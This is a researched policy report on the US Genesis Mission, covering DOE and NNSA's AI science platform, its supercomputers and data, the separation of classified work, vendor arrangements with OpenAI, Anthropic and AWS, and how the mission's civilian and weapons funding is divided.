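Supercomputers do the heaviest calculations. The main open ones are Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Berkeley. According to its March slides, the Department of Energy is adding others, including Lux in partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle.

The American Science Cloud connects these machines to data and instruments elsewhere. In ESnet's *Q&A* (2026), the project's deputy leader, Inder Monga, says a fast network already joins the 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities, but working across them takes dozens of login systems. The user facilities have large instruments that outside scientists can use. A chemist might have X-ray images at one laboratory, computing time at another and a useful AI model at a third. The cloud would let the chemist use all three with one login, along with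 commercial clouds and AI models. DOE launched the project in October 2025, a month before Trump's order, and Genesis then took it over.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds tools that prepare data, evaluate models and coordinate agents. Researchers can also use language models that run on Argonne's computers. The Department of Energy and industry partners have announced open-weight models for science, which outsiders can download and run themselves.

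Automated laboratories would carry out the experiments. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) noted that Trump's order calls for a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In such a platform, the results of one experiment help to choose the next. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory already has a small example, in which AI agents plan how to make one metal settle out of a liquid as a solid, examine the result, adjust the conditions and try again. The Department of Energy reports that the system has recovered magnesium from oilfield water and samarium from magnets.

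| Part | In use by late 2026 | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter for open science; El Capitan and Venado for weapons work | Discovery at Oak Ridge, Doudna at Berkeley, Mission and Vision at Los Alamos |
| American Science Cloud | Early services for Genesis teams | One system across all the laboratories |
| AI models | Language models at Argonne; research agents from Los Alamos | Hundreds of specialised scientific models |
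| Automated laboratories | Separate systems such as Pacific Northwest's | Agents that run whole facilities |
| Data services | First datasets in preparation | A shared store that agents can read and add to |

The cloud works but is unfinished. The first round of awards gives 342 organisations access to it, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The Department of Energy's project website, *American Science Cloud*, describes teams using "early prototypes" and explains what the cloud will do "once deployed".

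The timetable in *A National Security AI Platform*, by the Livermore researcher Bremer, calls for a basic version of the platform in fiscal year 2026, agents that steer their own work for days at a time in 2027, and agents that "drive facilities" in 2028. Bremer also expects scientific productivity to double by 2028, about seven years sooner than DOE promised in its press release. Another 2028 goal, "Expansion of scale", is followed by the note "better define this", so the timetable is best read as a working draft.

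People who build Genesis agents recommend a more cautious approach in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a set of slides from July 2026. An agent that searches scientific papers would need an activity log, a spending limit and a list of permitted tools. An agent that controls instruments or hazardous equipment would need a fixed procedure, as few permissions as possible, independent measurements and a kill switch. Developers would give an agent more freedom only when its record justified it. That is a better rule than following a timetable, especially since Bremer's plan extends to the plants that make warheads. However, NNSA does not have to follow these recommendations.

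### Who is building it

The weapons laboratories have had a large part in designing the platform. Nine of the 17 people Bremer lists on the mission's technical leadership team work at Livermore, Los Alamos or Sandia. The teams for models, infrastructure, data and partnerships each have two leaders, one from a weapons laboratory and one from another laboratory.

NNSA also helped choose the problems the platform would address. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory slides, offices across DOE submitted 134 ideas in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. A first review kept 33, including nine from NNSA, and officials merged these into the 26 challenges.

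Nine of the platform's 17 leaders come from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, which is good evidence that DOE designed the platform with weapons work in mind from the start. It doesn't show that weapons are the platform's main purpose. The three laboratories have some of DOE's most experienced computer scientists, who would be obvious choices for a civilian programme too, and the other eight leaders come from elsewhere.

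### What makes data usable

Most scientific data is hard to use for AI because people collected it for other purposes. Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 X-ray images of battery electrodes, and a team wants to train a model to find cracks in them. The team would have to deal with four things.

- **Format.** If one instrument records sizes in micrometres and another in nanometres, a model that mixes them up will treat some cracks as a thousand times too large.
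- **Labels.** Someone has to mark the cracks. At two minutes an image, that would take almost 1,700 hours, so the team would probably label a sample by hand and use software for the rest.
- **Provenance.** This is the record of where each image came from and what people did to it. If the laboratory photographed most of the cracked electrodes with a new camera, the model might learn to recognise the camera. Provenance records would let the team discover this.
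- **Access rights.** A battery company might allow the laboratory to study its electrodes but not to share the images. The permission has to stay with each file when it moves.

DOE wants its data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable ("FAIR"). Labels are often the scarcest part of the data. At DARHT, the Los Alamos X-ray facility, the labels were in handwritten logbooks.

Access rights become harder to manage when companies and universities share a platform. IFP recommends systems that give different users access to different subsets of data and models, so that partners can work together without exposing their intellectual property. The classified side needs much stricter access controls of the same kind.

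### From a particle collider to a trained model

TREASURE, a project at Fermilab near Chicago, is an example of the work the open side of the platform is meant to support. Physicists usually analyse each experiment's collisions separately. TREASURE's team is converting data from different particle detectors into a common form so that one AI model can learn from all of it. The Department of Energy hopes this will improve measurements of the Higgs boson and help physicists search for unknown particles.

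A dataset of this kind goes through several stages before anyone can train a model on it:

1. Particles collide inside a detector, and its sensors record electrical signals.
2. Software works out which particles probably caused the signals, and estimates their energies and directions.
3. The team puts the results from different detectors into the same units and format, keeping a record of which detector each one came from.
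4. Software turns each collision into a series of tokens, the small units that language models also use.
5. The model learns by predicting tokens that the team has hidden from it. This needs no human labels, because the hidden token is the answer.
6. The team then trains the model for a particular task on simulated collisions, in which the true particles are known, and tests it on real ones.

Turning measurements into tokens loses some detail, which matters when physicists are looking for small differences. In a simple scheme, each token might cover a range of five gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy in particle physics. Particles with 46 and 49 gigaelectronvolts would get the same token, so the model could not tell them apart. Narrower ranges would keep more detail, but the model would have more tokens to learn and fewer examples of each.

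The model could also learn the quirks of the detectors instead of the physics. One check is to train it on one detector's data and test it on another's. DOE says the team is still building the datasets, so the benefits for physics remain a goal.

### The other datasets

The Department of Energy's challenges draw on many other data collections. The table follows the department's March list, except for the last column, which is an estimate based on the kind of data.

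| Collection | What it contains | Likely access |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the sky | Mostly open |
| Materials | Measurements from X-ray, neutron and nanoscale facilities | Mostly open |
| Biology | Genes and physical traits of organisms | Mostly open, with limits on dangerous organisms |
| Underground energy | Geological, chemical and water data | Mixed, because companies own some of it |
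| Energy systems | Operating records from reactors, accelerators and the grid | Mixed |
| Manufacturing | Data from machines, products and supply chains | Mostly restricted to partners |
| Nuclear history | Reports, notes and images, including those of weapons tests | Partly classified |
| Nuclear threats | Satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence | Largely classified |
| Nuclear forensics | Signatures of radioactive materials | Partly classified |

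DOE's list includes no sizes, and Bremer promises "the world's largest and most capable scientific AI data lake" without giving a figure. Size is a poor measure of value because a few thousand well-labelled experiments can be more useful than a huge store of unlabelled images. IFP's example of success is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It became valuable for AI when researchers used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

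### How the classified side stays separate

Most classified government information is secret because an official decided to classify it. But the Atomic Energy Act makes Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, classified from the moment someone creates it. An AI agent on an open network could produce Restricted Data by accident if it worked out a detail of weapon design from unclassified papers. DOE would need to check what its agents on open networks produce as well as what they read.

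The laboratories require clearances and apply the need-to-know rule, and they also keep Restricted Data on separate networks with no ordinary connection to the internet. Staff can bring an open file onto such a network fairly easily, since they mainly have to check it for malicious software, but taking a file out is much harder because someone must make sure it contains no secrets.

Trained AI models are especially difficult to move off the classified side because nobody can read through billions of numerical weights, as a reviewer would a report, and be certain what they reveal. If a laboratory trained an open model further on weapons-test data, the safest course would be to keep the new version classified permanently.

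### NNSA's cloud with Amazon

NNSA began its part of the platform with a pilot. In January 2026, its weapons programme paid for a $10 million "AWS Genesis Demonstrator" to test AI in a classified cloud run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. NNSA told FedScoop that the results would inform "the design of the broader Genesis initiative".

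On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a larger cloud with AWS. It is the first to receive NNSA's "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data (Restricted Data classified at the Secret level). NNSA will use it for its first Genesis work and for engineering, simulation and data analysis. The cloud will give warhead designers and manufacturers shared tools, which the challenge on design and production requires. It also begins to address the Livermore director's complaint that the sites had not agreed on networks and software.

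Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, wants a commercial cloud because he considers government purchasing too slow for AI. "We can no longer have a five- to seven-year procurement cycle", he said at an AWS event, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). He also said that while DOE leaders such as Darío Gil bring industry into Genesis, NNSA's administrator has "to run the dark side of that".

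Amazon says it gives the national laboratories access to its own chips and to advanced AI models, but NNSA did not name any AI models in its announcement. The arrangement makes NNSA more dependent on one supplier. Microsoft has clouds for Secret and Top Secret government data, so NNSA may have other options, although each would need approval to handle Restricted Data.

NNSA had already announced what it called "the first tangible demonstration of the platform", a flight-test vehicle named Aires Tide. Scientists dropped it twice in May from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. NNSA (2026) says the project was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing.

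The tests took place before NNSA announced its new cloud and before DOE chose the first research teams. NNSA credits the supercomputers Venado and El Capitan with helping to design the vehicle, and both belong to the weapons programme. Aires Tide is therefore better evidence for combining AI with 3D printing than for the shared platform. It also avoided some of the hardest parts of making a warhead, since a test vehicle does not have to stay reliable for decades.

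### OpenAI at Los Alamos

OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented commercial model on the classified side. According to Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the model's weights. Staff installed the model on Venado, which scientists were then using for many kinds of research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes Keating at length.

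By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories can use it, according to NNSA (2025). The move cut off several open research projects, so weapons work displaced civilian science, at least for a time. Keating reports that this was a major reason for buying two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Los Alamos expected both in the summer of 2026, but a later NNSA announcement still described them as planned.

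Staff told Keating that o3 could be used to help design an explosive that would not go off if dropped, or to make warhead components cheaper, easier or safer to manufacture. The model was popular immediately. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," said Grider, whom Keating interviewed.

That dependence could be a problem because o3 sometimes gives confident answers that are wrong. A commenter on van der Weij's post hoped that the laboratory used o3 only for tasks whose answers people could check. Chemists can check a proposed explosive fairly well by simulating it and testing small samples, but a summary of why engineers made a decision in 1975 is harder to check.

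OpenAI has released much stronger models since 2025, so a copy that arrived in a briefcase would be badly out of date unless Los Alamos replaced it. A classified cloud could make updates easier, but the laboratories would have to test each new model because it may make different mistakes.

### Anthropic after the government ban

Anthropic had a larger presence at Livermore than OpenAI. In July 2025 the laboratory made Anthropic's model, Claude, available to all of its roughly 10,000 staff for research that included "nuclear deterrence", according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (Anthropic, 2025). In August, NNSA and Anthropic worked together on a tool to detect people using AI to seek dangerous nuclear knowledge. In December, Anthropic joined Genesis and offered DOE its models and a team of engineers who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific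 instruments.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions, and wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cites a Washington Post report that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

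The Livermore and Berkeley laboratories were using Claude at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). DOE began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. By 18 March the Genesis website no longer listed Anthropic as a collaborator, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

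Later that month, a federal judge blocked the ban, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. The ruling let agencies use Claude again but did not require them to. IFP still listed Anthropic among the organisations that had signed agreements with DOE in an analysis written shortly before the department chose the July projects. The agreement may have survived, but that would not show that Livermore's staff can use Claude again.

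The dispute had little to do with how well Claude worked in a laboratory, but it could have forced thousands of researchers to change tools within months. DOE can reduce that risk by making its agents work with models from several companies. The Livermore slides similarly recommend putting multiple systems for running agents behind one common interface.

### What can move between the two sides

The easiest things to move are those that never contained secrets.

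| What could move | From open to classified | From classified to open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, after a security check | Yes, if reviewers find no secrets in it |
| Trained AI models | Yes, after a security check | Probably not, if they have learned from secrets |
| Data | Yes, if its owner agrees | Only after declassification |

Pacific Northwest's metal recovery system is an open method that could help the weapons programme. Its agents already search for better ways to separate metals, much as NNSA wants agents to do for plutonium. DOE says they could shorten the work "from months or years to days". NNSA could reuse much of the software that plans experiments and learns from them, but it could not copy the results directly, because plutonium has unusual chemistry and needs sealed equipment.

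The open side also gets tools from the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos developed URSA, a group of AI agents that plan research, write code and read scientific papers. Researchers have used it to design fusion capsules, and DOE has adapted it for the shared platform. DOE will also add models and data from MALA, which Sandia developed with a German research centre to predict how electrons behave in materials.

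MALA shows why such tools are useful to both sides. The cost of the standard calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms:

cost ∝ (number of atoms)³

A calculation for 2,000 atoms takes about 1,000 times as much computation as one for 200. MALA learns from smaller calculations and is more than 5,000 times faster than the direct calculation for 2,000 atoms. Its developers have used it for more than 100,000 atoms. A battery researcher and a warhead engineer could both benefit from that speed, though each would have to train the model on suitable materials.

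Livermore's computers make this kind of exchange easier. Its unclassified machine, Tuolumne, has the same components as its classified one, El Capitan. A team can write and test a program on Tuolumne, and weapons scientists can then run it on El Capitan with few changes.

Official documents encourage this sharing but give few details about its limits. In its March slides, DOE describes "strong collaboration" between the platform teams funded by the Office of Science and those funded by NNSA, and says laboratories from both sides are developing the platform's core together. Bremer wants models and data to work across DOE's facilities and the warhead plants. NNSA says only that its cloud maintains the "boundaries" its mission requires. In March, a group of experts from across DOE was still working out a plan for cybersecurity and vetting the platform's users.

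The exchange will probably favour the weapons side. NNSA can copy almost anything useful from the open platform, but improvements that depend on secret data have to stay on the weapons side. If weapons scientists used URSA for a year on classified experiments, they could share a correction to its code after a review, but not the agents' memory of which experiments worked.

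## Where the money has gone

NNSA can use many of the open platform's tools without paying to develop them, but its own spending on Genesis is hard to trace. DOE has published a budget, a list of topics and the results for the civilian side. Budget documents show only a few large sums for the weapons side, and most of these are not labeled as Genesis.

NNSA has eight of the original 26 challenges, or 31%. Its share of the money could be very different, since one challenge might receive $100 million and another nothing.

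### A call without weapons topics

DOE's March 2026 call for proposals offered $293.76 million and listed 21 topics, divided into 99 focus areas. IFP complained that the topics overlap only partly with the 26 challenges.

| Group | Challenges on the February list | Topics in the March call |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian challenges in both | 17 | 17 |
| Buildings | 1 | 0 |
| NNSA challenges | 8 | 0 |
| Shared needs of the platform | 0 | 4 |
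| Total | 26 | 21 |

The four extra topics are software for supercomputers, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity for AI-driven research, and the flow of fluids through energy equipment.

NNSA did not issue the call, and the Department of Energy's official listing mentions NNSA only as a source of data and expertise for the teams. The department's slides for applicants gave no budget for NNSA's separate work on its own challenges.

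Although the call excluded weapons topics, NNSA's sites could still compete for the civilian money. The Department of Energy let all 17 national laboratories lead projects, including the three that design warheads, and applied the same rule to other sites run under the same kind of contract. A warhead plant could therefore have led a project on civilian manufacturing.

### What the awards paid for

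DOE offered two sizes of award. Phase I teams have nine months to show that AI can improve a particular piece of research. Phase II funds larger teams for three years, and DOE expected each project to cost $6 million to $15 million. Phase I teams can apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, but DOE expects to choose only a small fraction of them.

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the first selected projects in July. According to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The subjects include nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and commercial fusion. The largest project, which is for civilian nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years, four times the top of DOE's expected range. Its team will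 use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and cut their operating costs.

In October DOE added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes Phase II projects on these subjects, among others:

- a digital twin of SPARC, a fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing
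- the structure of RNA, to help engineer hardier crops and microbes
- the basic particles of matter
- underground reservoirs for geothermal power
- the extraction of rare-earth elements
- the design of enzymes
- microchips for space, high radiation and extreme cold
- software to design and run particle accelerators
- error correction for quantum computers

The microchip project has the most obvious military use, because warheads and military satellites need electronics that survive radiation. But Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, leads the project, and physicists need such chips for their detectors too.

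DOE gives the first-year total as 297 projects, although 278 and 18 make 296. It may have added one between the two announcements.

The amounts are harder to reconcile. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, said in July that more than $250 million from DOE's budget would go to the research awards, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Adding October's $159 million gives more than $409 million, well above the $294 million in the call. The likeliest explanation is that the larger projects run for three years, while the call covers only money that DOE already had. If DOE spreads the October awards and the $60 million project evenly over three years, the first year costs about $263 million:

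250 − 60 + (60 ÷ 3) + (159 ÷ 3) = 263

That fits within the call, and it means that about $146 million of the promised money depends on future votes in Congress. DOE can also cancel an award while it negotiates the terms with the team.

The totals leave out some of the cost. DOE allocates its supercomputer time separately and expects teams to request more than is available. Companies must also pay at least 20% of the cost of their research, or half if they are demonstrating a product.

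Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports that DOE announced $96 million for early-career researchers along with the October awards. DOE has long funded young scientists under other programmes, so adding this sum to the Genesis total would be a mistake without knowing what the money is for.

### The platform and the partners' pledges

DOE has also awarded $320 million to develop the shared platform, according to IFP. That is slightly more than the whole call for research projects. This award is the hardest part of the civilian money to categorize, because NNSA can use much of what the money buys.

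The largest sum from outside the government is more than $800 million from the Genesis Mission Consortium, a group of companies and other organisations that DOE set up in February. AIP cautions that this may include non-cash contributions. Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units by which companies charge for using their models.

Google's $40 million in credits can be very useful to scientists, but a laboratory cannot use them to hire a chemist or repair an X-ray machine. They may also cost Google much less than $40 million to provide, if it values them at the prices its customers pay. Adding the consortium's $800 million to DOE's awards would therefore overstate how much money Genesis has.

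### What NNSA has to spend

The clearest figure for weapons funding is in the 2025 reconciliation law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Congress gave NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI" and gave DOE another $150 million for civilian AI research. NNSA received 43% of the $265 million total.

This is a larger share than NNSA's 31% of the challenges, and Congress chose the split. But it passed the law in July 2025, more than four months before President Trump launched Genesis, so the split shows what Congress wanted from AI at DOE rather than officials' later aims for Genesis. IFP still counts both amounts among the sources of Genesis funding.

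If NNSA spent the whole $115 million on its eight challenges, each would get about $14 million on average, about the same as the 21 topics in the civilian call. NNSA would then have 28% of the money for challenges, close to its 31% share of the list. Including the $320 million platform would lower the figure to 16%, but 28% is the fairer comparison because the platform serves both NNSA and civilian work.

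The assumption could easily be wrong, because some of the $115 million may have gone into the platform and NNSA may have added money from its regular budget. Officials have explicitly labelled only one weapons-side sum as Genesis, the $10 million cloud pilot with Amazon. NNSA may have paid for that pilot out of the $115 million, so adding the two amounts could count the same money twice.

NNSA's regular budget is far larger. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27.44 billion for weapons activities, 35% more than in 2026, including $910 million for simulation and computing, about three times the civilian Genesis call. NNSA has paid for supercomputers and weapons codes since long before Genesis, and would need most of this money without it. Some of the money will surely support Genesis too, as NNSA's supercomputers did when they helped design the Aires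 Tide test vehicle. But nobody outside NNSA can tell how much, because the same supercomputer may run ordinary weapons simulations and train Genesis models.

The identifiable Genesis money for weapons work is between $10 million and $115 million, and the true figure may be higher. The public call has no weapons topics, but that is weak evidence that NNSA's part is small. At the rate of its 2027 request, the weapons programme would spend as much as the entire call in about four days, so it has no need to compete with universities for grants.

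AI is still a minor expense in the weapons programme, and nearly all the money for new warheads and factories would remain if Genesis ended. Congress gave NNSA $3.885 billion in the reconciliation law, 3% of it for AI. The law provided $750 million for the plants and processes behind each of a warhead's two stages, $1 billion for construction, and $400 million for the warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile. Even the whole $910 million for computing is only about 3% of the 2027 weapons request.

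### The request for 2027 and the response in Congress

The administration's biggest single request for Genesis is on the civilian side. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would coordinate Genesis across the department. The money would support several AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, neither of which is a weapons laboratory. DOE would pay for this with uncommitted infrastructure money that Congress provided under President Biden.

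| DOE account | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons activities | $20.38 billion | $27.44 billion | +$7.06 billion |
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | −$1.11 billion |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | None | $1.20 billion | +$1.20 billion |

The requested increase for weapons is almost as large as the entire request for the Office of Science. The increase shows a good deal about the administration's priorities for DOE but little about Genesis, because most of it is for plants, materials and warheads.

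Congress decides on the money in two stages. The armed services committees write a bill that authorises defence programmes, including NNSA's, and the appropriations committees write the bills that provide the funds. Both armed services committees backed roughly what NNSA requested, and the House passed its authorisation bill in July by 216 votes to 212.

In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $22.07 billion for weapons activities, $5.37 billion less than the request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee pointed out that NNSA still had $2.61 billion in uncommitted funds. If enacted, the committee's figure would still be $1.7 billion, or 8%, more than NNSA received for weapons in 2026. IFP reported that the House had signalled it would not include the extra $1.2 billion for the AI office meant to run Genesis. The office would get nothing if that position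 became law.

In mid-July the Senate Appropriations Committee had still not produced its version. Later that month, AIP warned that Congress was running out of time before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. When Congress misses that deadline, it usually passes stopgap bills that hold spending near the previous year's level and do not let agencies start new programmes. A delay is therefore worse for a new AI office than for NNSA, which can continue on its large existing budget.

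House appropriators told NNSA to work with industry and universities on Genesis, following the example of the Exascale Computing Initiative, in which NNSA and the Office of Science together developed the current generation of supercomputers. The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended the same model, partly to improve "the effectiveness of U.S. strategic assets", a phrase that normally includes nuclear weapons. The committee's recommendation is better evidence of a military purpose than most of the budget figures, although it shows what the committee wants from Genesis rather than what DOE has done.

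### The Defense Department and the $5 billion

When Genesis expanded beyond DOE in July, the government announced a much higher cost for it. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several agencies are contributing. The largest contribution AIP itemises is from the Defense Department, which said it was "on track" to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. NASA's administrator estimated that his agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years.

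The table lists the sums that can reasonably be compared. It leaves out the July and October awards, because the call already covers their first year, and the $150 million for civilian AI research, because DOE may have used it for the call or the platform. It also leaves out NNSA's $910 million for computing, most of which is probably not for Genesis.

| Money | Amount | Mainly for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
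| Shared platform | $320 million | Civilian science and weapons research | Awarded |
| March 2026 call | $294 million | Civilian research | Mostly awarded |
| NNSA's AI money from the 2025 law | $115 million | Nuclear security | Provided; may overlap with the platform |
| Defense Department, 2026 | Over $200 million | Military and some medical research | Planned in July |
| Defense Department, 2027 | Over $1.3 billion | Military and some medical research | Depends on Congress |
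| NASA | Over $100 million | Space | Estimate for several years |
| Consortium | Over $800 million | Support for Genesis teams | Pledged, partly in kind |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | $1.2 billion | Supercomputers and coordination | Requested |

These amounts come to about $4.3 billion. Contributions from other agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health, could account for the rest of the $5 billion, though the White House may have added up its total differently. Well over half of the $4.3 billion consists of pledges or of money that Congress had not approved when officials announced it.

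The Defense Department has committed more than $1.5 billion to Genesis, about five times the civilian call and 30% of the advertised $5 billion. This strengthens the case that Genesis has a large military side. Scoles could not have included these commitments in her June article.

This money should not all be counted as weapons funding, let alone nuclear weapons funding. The July list includes the joint challenge with NNSA on designing weapons faster, but the Department of Energy also gives the Defense Department a part in discovering new drugs, using its laboratories for screening and testing. AIP does not report how the $1.5 billion is divided among the challenges. Some of it may also fund research that the military was already planning and has now placed under the Genesis name, which would make the mission look bigger without adding any work.

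### Whether Genesis is taking money from other research

The public argument about Genesis money has been more about other science than about weapons. In a November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

Congress gave DOE little new money for Genesis. IFP found that most of the funding for the call and the platform came from DOE's regular budget, including efforts the Office of Science already supported, and from funds that laboratories can spend on research of their own choosing. DOE lists physics, fusion, biology and materials among the Office of Science programmes funding the call. Money these programmes put into Genesis is not available for their other grants.

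Suppose a physics programme has $100 million for new projects and puts $10 million into the Genesis call. A physicist who uses AI to analyse particle collisions can compete for all $100 million, while one building a new detector without AI can compete for only $90 million. Gil could fairly say that the $10 million still pays for physics, and the physicist building the detector could just as fairly say that the programme has moved money away from her work.

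The amounts so far are modest. The whole call equals 3.6% of the Office of Science's 2026 budget, and five other offices share the cost. But some fields could still lose a lot of funding, especially those with too little data for AI to be useful. IFP advises DOE to keep funding basic research outside Genesis, since small early grants from the department contributed to unplanned discoveries.

The 2027 request gives the critics a stronger argument. The Office of Science would lose $1.11 billion while the new AI office gained $1.2 billion, leaving the total under Gil almost unchanged. The AI office would draw on old infrastructure funds, so DOE would not, strictly speaking, be moving money from one office to the other. But DOE could have used those funds to add AI research to the existing science budget, and instead it proposed to cut that budget.

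## How the department and its weapons agency describe the mission

Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has to convince scientists, companies and students that the mission will help them, while Brandon Williams has to convince Congress and the military that NNSA can deliver warheads faster. Both support Genesis, but they describe it so differently that a listener could easily think they were talking about two programmes.

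### Three pillars and one slogan

The Department of Energy (DOE) included nuclear weapons work in the Genesis Mission from the day President Trump signed the order. Its launch press release lists three pillars: energy dominance, discovery science and national security. The third covers AI for keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable, and faster development of "defense-ready materials".

A visitor to the Genesis website could easily miss the nuclear weapons work. The Department of Energy introduces Genesis as a "National Mission to Accelerate Science Through Artificial Intelligence" and gives three examples for each pillar. The national security examples, on materials and manufacturing, match those in the department's March slides and do not mention warheads. However, the manufacturing example describes the same loop between design and production that NNSA wants for warheads.

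The Department of Energy's main page about the mission names all three pillars, then sums up the work as "All to accelerate scientific discovery". The White House's launch fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), has a similar emphasis in its full title, which ends with "to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery". Discovery is one of three aims in DOE's list, but the slogan presents it as the purpose of all the work. That is wrong for the warhead challenges, because DOE wants new weapons sooner and any discoveries are a means to that end.

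The Department of Energy does name NNSA beside the national laboratories on a web page about partners, and explains that the Genesis platform will use NNSA's data and research facilities. The department does not explain there what NNSA wants from Genesis.

### Gil's "internet of science"

Gil usually describes the mission as "an internet of science", in which AI agents would connect supercomputers and, later, quantum computers to speed up research. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that he used the phrase at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) event in June and promised to double the productivity of American research. He listed national security among the subjects of the challenges but did not dwell on weapons.

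Gil also said he talks about AI in this way because the industry "has not done a wonderful job telling the AI story", and he wanted to bring the discussion "back to purpose" and attract more students into science. So the emphasis on science is partly deliberate public relations, though Gil was trying to improve AI's reputation rather than distract people from warheads.

The targets he named in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) are also civilian: reliable quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. Three months later, he chose fusion and quantum computing as the breakthroughs that excited him most, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. He also wanted Congress to spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law to make Genesis last.

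In *Darío Gil*, a Scientific American interview for a series on young scientists, Gil compared AI and quantum computers with telescopes and microscopes. He did not mention weapons, but the omission means little because the questions were about the state of American science and advice for new researchers.

Gil was more open about strategic competition in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (Gil, 2025), which he wrote to DOE staff four days after the launch. He called China "our most formidable competitor and adversary" and science and engineering "the new currency of strategic power". He told staff that the challenges would cover all of DOE's missions, including national security. He also said Genesis would need companies and universities, unlike the Manhattan Project, which the government ran alone and in secret.

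In the letter, Gil says he wants the national laboratories, including Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, to double their productivity in about five years, half the time set in the public target. He does not explain what that would mean at a laboratory that designs warheads. It could mean more scientific papers or more warhead designs.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

In the autumn of 2026, DOE replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)" on its Genesis pages under a presidential order that applied to every federal agency. The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, exempts existing contracts and grants, and directs the President's science adviser to draft a proper definition within 60 days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

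The Department of Energy (DOE) page *What is Super Intelligence?* defines superintelligence as machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which is broad enough that it would include an email spam filter. Outside the government, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The department did not replace "AI" everywhere on the page, which still mentions "AI testbeds" and "the global AI race". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the 12 larger research projects DOE announced in October have "AI" in their names.

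The new term is not evidence that DOE has changed what it is building. But it could make the nuclear challenges sound much more alarming than they are, since a reader might imagine a superhuman machine working on warheads.

The Department of Energy also changed a heading on the main page from the platform's official name, the American Science and Security Platform, to "The Genesis Mission Platform", which drops the word "security". This may just be tidying, because national security is still in the first sentence of the page.

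### What NNSA says it wants

Within a week of the launch, on 1 December 2025, NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities for ideas on building AI for classified work. In its announcement, NNSA (2025) described its part of Genesis as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and strengthening efforts against nuclear proliferation.

DOE and NNSA published parallel requests in the same week. NNSA called its request "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", and DOE's had the subject line "Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models". Both asked about preparing data and building "self-improving" models for science or engineering. Only NNSA mentioned weapons when it explained why it wanted this technology. DOE's notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the purpose as advancing "scientific discovery, energy, and national security".

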